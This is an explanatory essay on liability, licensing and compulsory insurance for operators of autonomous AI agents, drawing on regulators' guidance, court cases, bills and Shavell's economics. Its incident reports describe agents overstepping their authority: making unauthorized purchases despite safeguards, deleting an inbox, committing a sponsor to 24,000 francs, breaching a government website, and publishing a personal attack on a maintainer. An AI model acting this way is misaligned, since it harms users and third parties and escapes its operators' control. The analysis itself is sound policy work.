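# Should operators of autonomous AI agents need licenses or mandatory insurance?

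## What an agent operator is and who pays for harm today

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions through software or machines, with little or no step-by-step human approval. For example, software that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and refunds the money is an agent, while software that explains the shop's returns policy is not, because it only produces text. Businesses now use agents for refunds, customer queries and marketing, and individuals use them to sort email and book travel.

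Agents make mistakes, and some of those mistakes cost other people money. Two proposals for dealing with this concern the operator, meaning the person or firm that puts an agent to work and sets its task, tools and permissions. Under one, operators would need a license. Under the other, they would have to carry liability insurance. Critics of both either think that existing law will do, or would place the burden on the developer, the company that builds the model or the agent product. (European Union law calls the operator a "deployer", and the EU's AI Act already gives deployers of some systems duties of their own.)

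### A refund agent and the people behind it

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, uses refunds as a worked example. Suppose a customer writes to a retailer that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the request against the law on faulty goods and the retailer's returns policy, and refunds £40 through the payment system. No employee sees the case unless the agent passes it on or somebody reads the logs later.

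Before that message arrived, several people had made choices that decided how it would go.

| Choice | Who makes it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer builds it; the retailer, or a vendor of refund software, selects it | The model misreads the complaint |
| Instructions | The retailer, often starting from a vendor's template | They leave out the shop's extended returns period |
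| Tools | The retailer, from those the product supports | The agent can alter customer records when it only needed to read them |
| Credentials (the passwords and keys that let the agent into other systems) | The retailer | One key opens the whole payments account |
| Spending limit | The retailer | With no cap, one misunderstanding repeats across a thousand orders |

The retailer makes most of these choices, so it is the operator. The CMA gives the missing returns period as an example of a fault, and it expects the business to catch such faults by having someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. The CMA also expects the business to correct its prompts or workflows quickly. The retailer cannot correct the model itself, so it can only choose another one or give the agent less to do.

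### Firms, services and people at home

The retailer runs an agent inside its own business. Customers may write to the agent, but they do not choose its tools or assign it tasks.

Meta is in a different position with Muse, a personal agent that it launched in the UK on 24 November 2026. A firm that offers an agent to the public shares the operator's choices with its customers. Meta supplies the agent and its settings, while the customer decides what to ask for and how much the agent may do without checking back. In a statement on the day of the launch, the CMA (2026) put the duty to explain those settings on suppliers, who "will always have far more information than their customers do". It also urged customers to check their permissions when they sign up and regularly afterwards. Under the definition above, Meta and the customer each operate Muse in part, so a law requiring operators to have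 licenses or insurance would have to specify whether it meant Meta, the customer or both.

Private individuals also run agents at home. The best-known of these agents is OpenClaw, free software whose history James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, outlines in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, it became hugely popular among programmers in late January 2026 under the name Clawdbot. Within a week it was renamed Moltbot, after a trademark complaint from the AI company Anthropic, and then OpenClaw. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can read email, manage a calendar, deploy code and execute commands. By March it had more than 260,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI, and an open-source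 foundation took over the project.

OpenClaw also acts when nobody is at the keyboard. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how the program starts on a schedule, keeps a memory between sessions and sends messages on the user's behalf. A home user makes nearly every choice in the table above, usually without a compliance department, and may add "skills" written by strangers. Li reports that a review of the marketplace for these skills had found 341 malicious exploits by February, and that they had compromised more than 9,000 installations.

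One company can be both developer and operator. A laboratory that tests its own unreleased agent on live computer systems is operating it, even if it never sells it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that in Europe, recent incidents have drawn attention to harm that agents cause during testing, before commercial deployment.

### Licenses, lists, certificates and policies

People who discuss these proposals often use "licensing" to cover registration and certification as well. A license is permission from an authority without which an activity is illegal. If retailers needed a license to run refund agents, an unlicensed retailer would break the law by switching its agent on, even if every refund was correct. Registration records the operator's identity on an official list without testing its fitness. This doesn't make operators more competent, but it gives an injured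 person a name and address. Certification is an assessor's statement that a person or system meets a standard. A retailer without a certificate may still run its agent, though it might lose customers.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays when the policyholder has that duty, up to a stated limit. Compulsory insurance is a legal duty to carry at least a stated minimum of this insurance, so that injured third parties can get paid. If the law does not hold the retailer liable for a particular loss, a liability policy ordinarily pays nothing for it, so requiring the retailer to carry one would not usually help the person harmed.

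### Whose loss it is

In February 2025 an experimental OpenAI agent spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs. The reporter had logged the agent into an online grocery account but had never authorized it to buy anything by itself, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report on ways of handling agent harms. A year later, according to Li, the agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In both cases, the person who had set the agent to work bore the loss.

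In a February 2026 case that Yao retells, the loss fell on a third party who had no say in the agent's instructions or permissions. The agent had submitted code to a shared software project, and a maintainer (someone who looks after the software) rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to respond to people and to blog, and had not read the post before it went out.

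Compulsory liability insurance normally covers only harm to other people. The legal minimum for motor insurance, for example, covers a pedestrian's injuries but not damage to the driver's own car. Requiring agent operators to carry liability insurance would therefore not have helped Yue, and it would have helped the maintainer only if the operator was liable and the policy covered damage to reputation.

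Some incidents cause losses to both the operator and a third party. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to bed. By morning, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Yao, the agent had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organizers threatened to ban him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman, the operator, lost money, and the organizers lost a sponsor they had expected. With a service like Muse, the type of loss depends on who counts as the operator. An unwanted purchase is the customer's own loss if the customer is the operator, but if Meta is the operator, it is a loss to a third party, and a compulsory policy might cover it.

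### Who pays under present law

The customer with the cracked kettle has the most direct claim under the contract with the retailer, which sold faulty goods and owes a remedy even if its agent refuses one. But contracts can also leave people with losses they did not expect. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer. Vendors commonly use contracts to cap what a business can recover from them. The CMA has told suppliers of personal agents that their terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible, and after talks with the regulator, Meta changed its terms for Muse to make them fairer to consumers.

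Contract law does not help strangers such as the maintainer, who usually have to prove negligence, meaning that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. That would be easy to prove against a retailer that never tested its agent or ignored months of complaints. It is harder to prove against an operator who took every sensible precaution. OpenAI had built safeguards specifically to stop its agent from making purchases without permission, but the agent bought the eggs anyway. Haykel takes the incident as a sign that agents may cause harm even when their design is not grossly negligent. Under negligence law, the victim bears the loss if nobody was careless.

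Foreseeability is a further difficulty, because courts generally limit negligence to harms of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. Yao points out that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user cannot predict the chain of steps an agent will choose. Some scholars answer that failures of this general type are foreseeable, even if each instance is not. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide the damages between user and developer. That seems right, and most of the money at stake depends on that division.

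The best-known decision so far is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days after travelling. He bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy required passengers to apply before travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, including what the chatbot supplied.

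Lawyers often cite the case, perhaps more than it warrants. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information; it did not issue a ticket or move any money. Still, the case illustrates that a firm is unlikely to succeed by blaming its own software.

An employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. Software is neither an employee nor a legal person, but Li regards it as settled that the law attributes an agent's acts to its owner. Li cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who assign responsibility to the principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. The CMA likewise says that under consumer law a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A breach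 can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and possibly an order to compensate consumers.

The analogy with employment is weaker when an agent changes its own goals halfway through a task. An employer can escape liability when an employee abandons the job for a private errand, which English and American lawyers call a "frolic". Yao thinks the comparison holds for agents that change their goals without checking back with the user, and would apply product liability in such cases, which would shift liability toward the developer. California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a standalone defense, but it does not set the shares that developer and user should pay.

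Product liability is the part of the law now changing fastest. It is a form of strict liability, which means that makers of defective products must pay for the harm those products cause even if the makers were careful. In the United States, Haykel writes, courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, which exempts it from these rules. The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

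The directive will cover less of the harm agents cause than its reputation suggests. According to ActuIA, a firm that sells an agent under its own brand becomes liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover a wrongly refused refund, an unwanted sponsorship or a drained business account. It also does not apply to a retailer that only uses an agent, because the retailer has not put a product on the market. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may well include OpenClaw.

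The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring such rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member in favor: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The UK is earlier in the process. Its law reform body, the Law Commission, is consulting on product liability until 14 January 2027 (*Product liability*).

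### The British regulators' answer

Four UK regulators say that existing law applies to AI agents. The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law and regulation apply to personal AI agents and how the four will cooperate as use of the agents grows. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects of firms that bring such agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

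Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was less confident six weeks before the joint statement. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that gaps would leave some people without redress. It also objected that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to prevent the harm.

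These two positions can be reconciled. Existing law applies to agents, and in nearly every case some person or company is in principle legally responsible. But it is often unclear who that is and how much they owe, which is why PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) could call the question "wide open" in the same year that Li called the principle settled. Regulators' powers also apply mainly to businesses. Consumer law binds traders, so if a private person's home agent publishes something false about a neighbor, the case is mostly a matter for the ordinary courts.

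### After the harm, and only against someone who can pay

Each of these routes to compensation is available only after something has gone wrong. The prospect of paying makes some operators careful beforehand, but how careful depends on how much they have to lose and how likely they think they are to be caught. Moffatt's defendant was easy to pursue because the airline's name was on the website and it could afford the fare difference many times over.

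Suppose instead that a one-person business with £2,000 in the bank gives an agent access to a client's systems, and the agent destroys records that cost £200,000 to rebuild. The client may win in court and collect almost nothing. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. This also gives the operator less reason to prevent the harm. Ordinary business insurance may not cover the damage, since some insurers now exclude AI losses from their policies. And if the agent acts through an anonymous account and the victim never learns who set it running, even a clear liability rule won't help the victim.

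Licensing and compulsory insurance are both meant to address this gap. A licensing requirement would let an authority stop an unfit operator before any harm occurs, and would create a record of who the operator is. Compulsory insurance would secure funds to cover the operator's liability before anyone needs to claim them.

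## The case for licensing operators

Supporters of licensing begin with harm that money cannot repair. If the retailer's agent wrongly refuses a £40 refund, the retailer can pay it later and the customer is roughly back where she started. But if the agent posts the customer database on a public website, no court can make the data private again. Liability and insurance pay after the harm is done, which does little for people with losses of this kind. Supporters conclude that an authority should check the operator's fitness before the agent starts work.

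Supporters of licensing also argue that it can help prevent repeat accidents. A licensing authority can suspend an operator's license the same day, whereas a lawsuit may take years, and the operator can usually keep the agent running in the meantime.

A license works by keeping people out. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* calls it "an act of exclusion" and cites a 1552 statute that required licenses for English alehouses to control disorder. The drawback is that licensing also shuts out careful operators who do not yet have a license.

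Current law requires some operators to be competent but rarely requires anyone to check. Under the EU's AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with suitable knowledge, training and authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act requires little more of deployers. Developers must design and explain oversight measures, but the paper finds no clear obligation for deployers to implement them. Rules are stricter in finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has warned firms that build agents that they may need its authorization (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*).

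### Three proposals for licensing the people who use agents

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal posted on a discussion forum, would require users of powerful AI systems to pass an exam. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, the futurist Sinead Bovell proposes licensing agents that spend money or sign contracts, on the model of a payment card. The most detailed plan is RealistSec's *The Autonomous License Compact*, which a pseudonymous author posted on GitHub after OpenClaw appeared. It would license both companies and the engineers who oversee their agents.

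| | Driver's-license plan | Payment-card plan | Company-and-engineer plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Anyone who uses an "advanced" system, meaning one in the EU AI Act's high-risk category | The person or company behind the agent | The engineer who approves the agent, and the company too if the agent does business work |
| For what | Any use of such a system | Spending money, signing contracts, moving assets | Running an agent outside a test environment |
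| Who grants it | Independent organizations, following requirements from an international standards body | A private company resembling Visa | Model providers run the exam; the choice of regulator is open |
| Test | An exam; five to twelve hours including study | Proof of identity | An exam and proof of identity |
| Penalty | Unspecified, for users and for suppliers who skip the check | Loss of the license for fraud | Loss of the license, which cuts the agent off from its model |

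The driver's-license plan targets malicious use and accidents inside organizations. An exam would prevent accidents much better than malicious use, since a fraudster can study for twelve hours as easily as anyone else. Background checks would do more to keep fraudsters out. *The AI Driver's Licence* cites a link between background checks on American gun buyers and a 15% drop in homicides, but leaves such checks out to keep the license cheap and quick to introduce. Its threshold, the EU's high-risk category, is also a poor fit for agents. That category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a home user who gives OpenClaw his email and bank password would probably not need a license. The paper also concedes that training users does not make the model behave safely.

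Bovell's threshold is better because it depends on what the agent can do. It would require a license for an agent that negotiates with other firms, but not for one that reads résumés. A company with 100,000 agents would tie the ones that handle large sums or outside negotiations to a single corporate license. A customer who wanted an agent to book flights would prove her identity to the licensor, and the agent would carry a license traceable to her. The airline would have to check the license before selling the ticket. If she used the agent for fraud, the licensor would revoke the license. If someone hacked the agent, the licensor would shut it down and deal with the fraud, much as a card company would.

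This scheme does not test whether the customer can give an agent sensible instructions. Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, would have passed the identity check. Despite its name, the plan is therefore closer to registration than to licensing. Other American proposals are openly registration schemes. A draft federal bill would have providers of personal agents register with the Federal Trade Commission, according to DLA Piper (2026), and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* proposes a federal register of agents that handle money, control devices or run code.

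RealistSec's proposal comes closest to a true operator license. A company would hold an operating permit, carry insurance and employ licensed "Principal Operators". A three-person startup with a customer service agent would need one Principal Operator, and a bank with several trading agents would need more. Junior engineers could write and test agents without a license, but a licensed colleague would have to sign off before an agent went live, as a professional engineer stamps the drawings for a bridge. The licensing exam copies a quiz that British financial rules require before people can buy certain crypto assets. A candidate who fails twice must wait 24 hours before trying again, and one who fails six times must get formal training or advice.

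Model providers would enforce the license. RealistSec estimates, without citing a source, that well over 90% of agents use a big provider's model over the internet. The provider would check the operator's license and grant access for 15 minutes at a time. If a regulator revoked the license, the provider would refuse the next renewal and the agent would stop planning.

The cutoff is not quite instant, although RealistSec calls it that. An agent that paid out one £40 refund every second could lose £36,000 in the 15 minutes before its access expired. Programs that the agent had already launched on other machines might also keep running. No provider can cut off a person who runs a model on their own computer. RealistSec admits this gap and suggests strict liability for those users, but that brings back the problem of defendants who cannot pay.

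The plan's weakest part is what it offers in return for the exam. Licensed users would get models with fewer safety restrictions, and providers would get legal protection against claims over what those users' agents did. The exam would then replace some of the developer's safeguards instead of adding to them. The plan would also move liability from developers to operators, which Parliament's human rights committee objected to.

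### Measured agency as a threshold

Any licensing law has to define which agents it covers, since few people would want to require a license for software that sorts a shopping list. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) suggests measuring how much agency a system has. It divides agency into preference rigidity (how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking anyone) and goal persistence (how persistently it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail).

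The measurement would use linear probes, simple detectors that estimate one quantity from the numbers inside a running model. Researchers would run the model through multi-step scenarios and look for a direction in its internal state that corresponds to a property such as persistence. One probe would measure the current level of that property. Software would then adjust the internal state along a direction supplied by a second probe until the measurement reached a target between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had done this with a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that it works for agency, and they acknowledge that the approach needs testing.

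They would use the readings for compulsory testing before release, limits in particular industries, insurance prices and an absolute ceiling. They do not list an operator license, but a legislature could require one above a chosen level. The retailer rents its model over the internet and cannot see inside it, so the developer would have to take the reading and report it. The reading also leaves out the permissions that the operator grants, so an agent that gives up easily can still do great damage if its one key gives it access to the whole payments account.

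*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes judging an agent's autonomy by its behavior instead. A developer would give a working agent to an outside assessor, such as the UK AI Security Institute, with evidence that it acts at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The assessor would run its own private tests and issue an "autonomy certificate". A licensing authority could use these certificates, and might exempt anyone whose agent was certified at a low level, although a certificate does not establish that the agent is safe.

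### The New York bill's "operator"

New York's Assembly bill A3356, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, would mainly license developers, not people who only run an agent. It would forbid anyone to operate a high-risk system in the state without a license from the Secretary of State, but it defines the operator as the person who "distributes and has control over the development of" the system. The kettle retailer does neither, so the operator of its refund agent is the company that made the software. Developers of high-risk systems would have to apply for a license, and a licensed company would need a supplemental license for each further system it develops. When the code is public, the operator is the platform that hosts it. For OpenClaw, that would apparently be GitHub, not the person running the agent at home.

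The bill defines "operator" but not the verb "operate", so an official could argue that the retailer operates its agent in the ordinary sense of the word. The definition of high risk is also very broad, covering any system that can significantly harm a person's financial interests. But most of the duties make sense only for a developer. Operators must keep a backup of every version of the system, and licensees need the Secretary's written consent before changing how the system's code makes decisions.

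Under the bill, the Secretary may refuse an applicant whose "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" do not command the community's confidence, but applicants do not have to pass an exam. Once licensed, an operator must set up an ethics and risk board of at least five people, which reports to the Secretary every year. The general civil penalty can be as high as the gain from the violation or the damage it caused, whichever is greater. A false statement in an application carries a fine of up to $500, six months in prison or both. Deliberately letting high-risk source code spread beyond control would be a felony.

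A3356 also puts both of the supporters' arguments into legal form. The Secretary could suspend a license for up to 30 days, without notice or a hearing, where there was a substantial risk of public harm. Its findings state that once dangerous code exists, people outside New York and the United States can obtain it, after which no law or existing technology can adequately prevent its misuse. That is a good reason to control who creates and releases such systems, but a poor reason to test the people who use them later, because by then the code has already been released and its release can't be undone.

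The bill has not come close to passing. Clyde Vanel introduced it in January 2025, and LegiList's *A 3356* lists it as still in committee, with its latest action on 7 January 2026. LegiScan's *New York Legislature* shows the session as adjourned. An earlier version, *Assembly Bill A8195*, also ended in committee.

Other AI licensing plans also focus on frontier models or the laboratories that build them. A briefing from the campaign group ControlAI refers to licenses for "developers and operators", but its three tiers apply to frontier models above set amounts of computing power. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require AI laboratories to get permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Counting every "AI licensing"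 bill as support for licensing operators would therefore overstate that support.

### Whom to license, in how many grades and for how long

A legislature that wanted to license operators would first have to decide whether to license individuals, firms or deployments (one agent set up for one job).

An authority can test individual license holders with an exam, but they may change jobs or nominally oversee far more agents than anyone could watch. A firm's license stays valid when staff leave and lets the authority inspect procedures, such as who reads the logs, but it reveals less about whether the employee who sets an agent's spending limit understands that limit. RealistSec would therefore license both individuals and firms.

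*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes approving each deployment separately, using a score that covers risk, alignment (whether the system does what people intend), effects on outsiders, control and auditability. This is the only option that examines the tools and credentials an agent actually has, which create much of the danger. It is also the slowest. A retailer with one agent for refunds, another for marketing and a third for stock would need three approvals, and perhaps new ones whenever it added a tool.

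*The AI Driver's Licence* favors a single grade of license because it is simple. But an exam hard enough for someone running a bank's trading agents would be unreasonable for someone whose agent books restaurants, and an easy exam would not show the bank's regulator whether the operator is competent. Having several grades solves this problem but creates disputes about which grade an agent belongs in, especially if its operator can give it new permissions in a minute.

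*The AI Driver's Licence* favors licenses that don't expire, though it allows that new models might justify an expiry date. The New York license would also last until the holder surrendered it or the Secretary suspended or revoked it, but the Secretary would review significant changes to the system. If the Secretary did not respond within 30 business days, or 60 with an extension, the change would count as approved. Minor updates and error corrections would be exempt. Without that exemption, requiring prior approval would conflict with the CMA's expectation that businesses fix faulty prompts quickly.

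Licensing could also begin with a trial period. The AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would license companies that deliver medical care through AI. A company would start with a two-year provisional license and get a full one once its service performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). This has the advantage of testing results instead of knowledge, but patients bear the risk during the trial. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get its provisional license based on its own sworn statement, so an overloaded regulator would end up licensing companies without checking them. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed.

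### Would a fitness check prevent the harm?

The argument for licensing assumes that careless or incompetent operators cause much of the harm. Some incidents fit that assumption. The operator whose agent attacked the software maintainer did not read the post before it was published, and Heyneman went to bed while his agent was negotiating. A short course might have helped both operators.

Other incidents involved experts. Yue worked at Meta Superintelligence Labs when OpenClaw deleted her inbox. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website, and Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator in response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI's engineers could presumably pass any government exam on agents. This counts against licensing by exam more than against licensing in general, because an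 inspector examining a firm's procedures might ask what an agent under test can reach on the open internet.

A few incidents that made the news cannot show how much harm operator incompetence causes. Better evidence would identify who could have prevented each failure and what they would have had to change. If the necessary change is usually to the model, licensing operators will achieve little.

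Licensing also assumes that a test can identify the people who would cause harm. An exam measures what candidates know on the day, but accidents depend on what they do months later, when they are busy and the agent has worked well so far. RealistSec would examine candidates on permissions, shutdown controls and agents that create other agents, but nobody has shown that people who know these sensible topics have fewer accidents. The nearest evidence comes from drivers and the licensed professions, where researchers can compare people who faced stricter and looser entry requirements. That evidence will not transfer perfectly, because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, whereas a car handles much the same the week after the driving test.

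The last assumption is that the threat of suspension changes operators' conduct. It probably does for the retailer, which would have to hire people to process refunds if it lost its license. A hobbyist running a model on his own computer has less to lose and can keep running it after a suspension. Research on whether disqualified drivers keep driving is relevant here, as are the disciplinary records of the professions, which show how often authorities use their power to suspend. An authority also has to connect an agent to a license before it can suspend that license, which it can't look up if the agent posts from an anonymous account.

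## The case for compulsory insurance

Licensing can keep out unfit operators, but a fit operator can still have an accident and lack the money to pay for it. Supporters of compulsory insurance want it to ensure that victims are compensated even if the operator cannot pay. They also want it to make operators more careful, because insurers would charge careless operators more or refuse to cover them.

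Compulsory insurance can compensate victims whose losses exceed what an operator can pay. If the one-person business with £2,000 in the bank had to carry a policy with a £250,000 limit, its client could recover the full £200,000 for the destroyed records, provided the policy covered lost data.

It is less obvious that insurance would make operators careful. People often take less care when someone else will bear the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Compulsory insurance could improve or worsen an operator's conduct, depending on how much the operator could lose if uninsured and how much the insurer can find out about that conduct.

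### Why operators with few assets take too little care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent for people who own little. Someone with $30,000 treats a judgment of $100,000 like a judgment of $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell concluded that such people take too little care and also take up risky activities that aren't worth the harm. He imagined an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because $100 million is the most it could pay.

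A small firm with an AI agent could be in the same position. Suppose it owns $1 million and its agent could cause $10 million of harm to strangers. The chance of this is 2% a year, or 1% if the firm spends $50,000 a year on testing, narrower permissions and someone to read the logs. Assume strict liability, so the firm owes the full $10 million whenever the accident happens.

Without care, the expected harm (the chance multiplied by the loss) is $200,000 a year. Spending $50,000 on care cuts this by half, so the care is worthwhile. But the firm cannot lose more than the $1 million it owns, so its own expected loss is only $20,000 without care and $10,000 with it. The firm takes no care because it would spend $50,000 to save $10,000.

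The firm also has too little reason to consider not running the agent. If the agent earns $60,000 a year, the firm nets $40,000, while other people bear most of the $200,000 in expected harm.

Now suppose that the law requires the firm to insure the full $10 million, and that the insurer can see whether the firm takes care. To keep things simple, the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The annual premium is $200,000 for a careless firm and $100,000 for a careful one. Taking care now saves the firm $100,000 in premiums and still costs $50,000, so the firm takes care. Running the agent then costs $150,000 a year in premium and care, so the firm will switch off an agent that earns only $60,000.

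The firm would not choose to buy this policy, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. The main argument for compulsory insurance is that the operators whose victims most need the cover have the least reason to buy it.

### How high the limit has to be

A legislature might well require less than $10 million of cover, say $2 million. After an accident, the insurer would pay $2 million, the firm would lose its own $1 million, and the victims would bear the other $7 million. Taking care would save the firm $30,000 ($20,000 on the premium and $10,000 in its own expected loss), which is less than the $50,000 that care costs. The requirement would therefore leave victims better off without making the firm more careful.

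Taking care breaks even at a policy limit of $4 million. The insurer and the firm then have $5 million at stake between them, so cutting the chance of losing it by one percentage point saves them $50,000 on average, which equals the cost of the care.

| Insurance | Firm's expected yearly cost without care | With care, before paying for the care | Saved by care | Is $50,000 of care worth it to the firm? |
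|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | No |
| $2 million limit, priced on care | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | No |
| $4 million limit, priced on care | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Breaks even |
| Full $10 million, priced on care | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Full $10 million, same price for everyone | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | No |

These figures don't include the premium, which the firm pays from its assets, so an insured firm has slightly less of its own money to lose.

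The limit needed to make care worthwhile also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so care removes its whole expected liability instead of half. If courts always judged care correctly, a limit of $1.5 million would be enough. But victims would receive nothing when an accident happened despite the firm's care. Under strict liability, the limit would have to be higher to produce the same care, but victims would be compensated more often.

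### When the insurer cannot see what the operator does

The last row of the table should worry supporters, because it shows what happens when the insurer cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one and has to charge both the same. With full cover, taking care saves the firm nothing, so it loses even the weak incentive it had without insurance. The insurer expects this and charges $200,000. Victims receive full compensation, but there are twice as many accidents as there would be with care.

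A deductible (the part of each loss that the policyholder pays) would not solve this, because the firm cannot pay more than the $1 million it owns. The deductible would therefore restore an incentive worth at most $10,000. When Shavell was writing, the Soviet Union took the opposite approach and banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would make people careless.

Full cover still helps in this case, because the firm would switch off the agent that earns only $60,000 rather than pay the $200,000 premium.

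Shavell expected insurers to be better at checking a firm's equipment than its behavior. They could verify that a utility had installed a safety device, but might not know how well the utility trained its staff. Similarly, an insurer can check whether a retailer's refund agent has a spending limit and which accounts its credentials can access, but will find it harder to check whether the employee who reviews the agent's decisions pays attention. Agents often keep detailed logs, which should help, but an operator can also change an agent's permissions right after an inspection.

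Inspection also costs money. An insurer can afford to audit a firm that pays $100,000 a year in premiums, but not somebody running OpenClaw at home who pays £50. Large companies are worth auditing, but many could pay for the harm without insurance. The argument from incentives is therefore strongest for small firms whose agents have a lot of power over other people's money or systems.

All of this is theory. Whether insurance mandates have in fact reduced accidents is a question for data from driving and hazardous industries.

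### Requiring assets instead of insurance

A legislature could also require operators to own a minimum amount of assets. In the example, a firm with $5 million would take care without insurance, because it would have enough of its own money at stake. A $5 million requirement would therefore make every permitted firm careful. It would also exclude the firm with $1 million, even if that firm's agent earned $300,000 a year and the firm could easily pay the $100,000 premium.

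*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares these two rules. If insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement, because people who have to buy cover take more care and pay for more of the harm they are expected to cause. If insurers cannot observe care, either rule may be better. An asset requirement shuts out some worthwhile operators, but it does not weaken the incentive to take care among those it lets in, as insurance can.

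The best amount of required insurance may be less than the full harm, since some people cannot afford full cover even though their activity is worth more than the harm it causes. Shavell worries less about this problem for firms, which may be able to borrow against future earnings. He favors requiring full cover when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes.

He makes an exception for harm to a firm's own customers. Customers who know about a risk will avoid the firm or pay it less, so it already has a reason to be careful. This argument is weak for shoppers, few of whom know how a retailer set up its refund agent. It is stronger for business clients, who can ask for proof of insurance before handing over a password. The case for compulsory insurance is strongest for harm to strangers, such as the software maintainer an agent attacked in a blog post, because they have no chance to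 ask for that proof.

Shavell is also skeptical about compensation as a reason for compulsory insurance, because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver it. He cites a 2002 estimate that victims in the United States received only 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers. He thinks the better justification for compulsory insurance is its effect on how much care people take. If he is right, the case for a mandate depends heavily on whether insurers can observe what operators do.

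### The European Parliament's plan for operators

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) proposed a law focused on operators. Parliament adopted the resolution in October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, and asked the European Commission to turn the attached draft into a formal proposal.

Under the draft, the operator of a high-risk AI system would have to carry liability insurance and would be strictly liable for harm, even if the operator had been careful or the system had acted autonomously. The Commission would keep a list of high-risk systems and review it at least every six months. Operators of other systems would be liable unless they proved that they were not at fault, for example by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed its updates.

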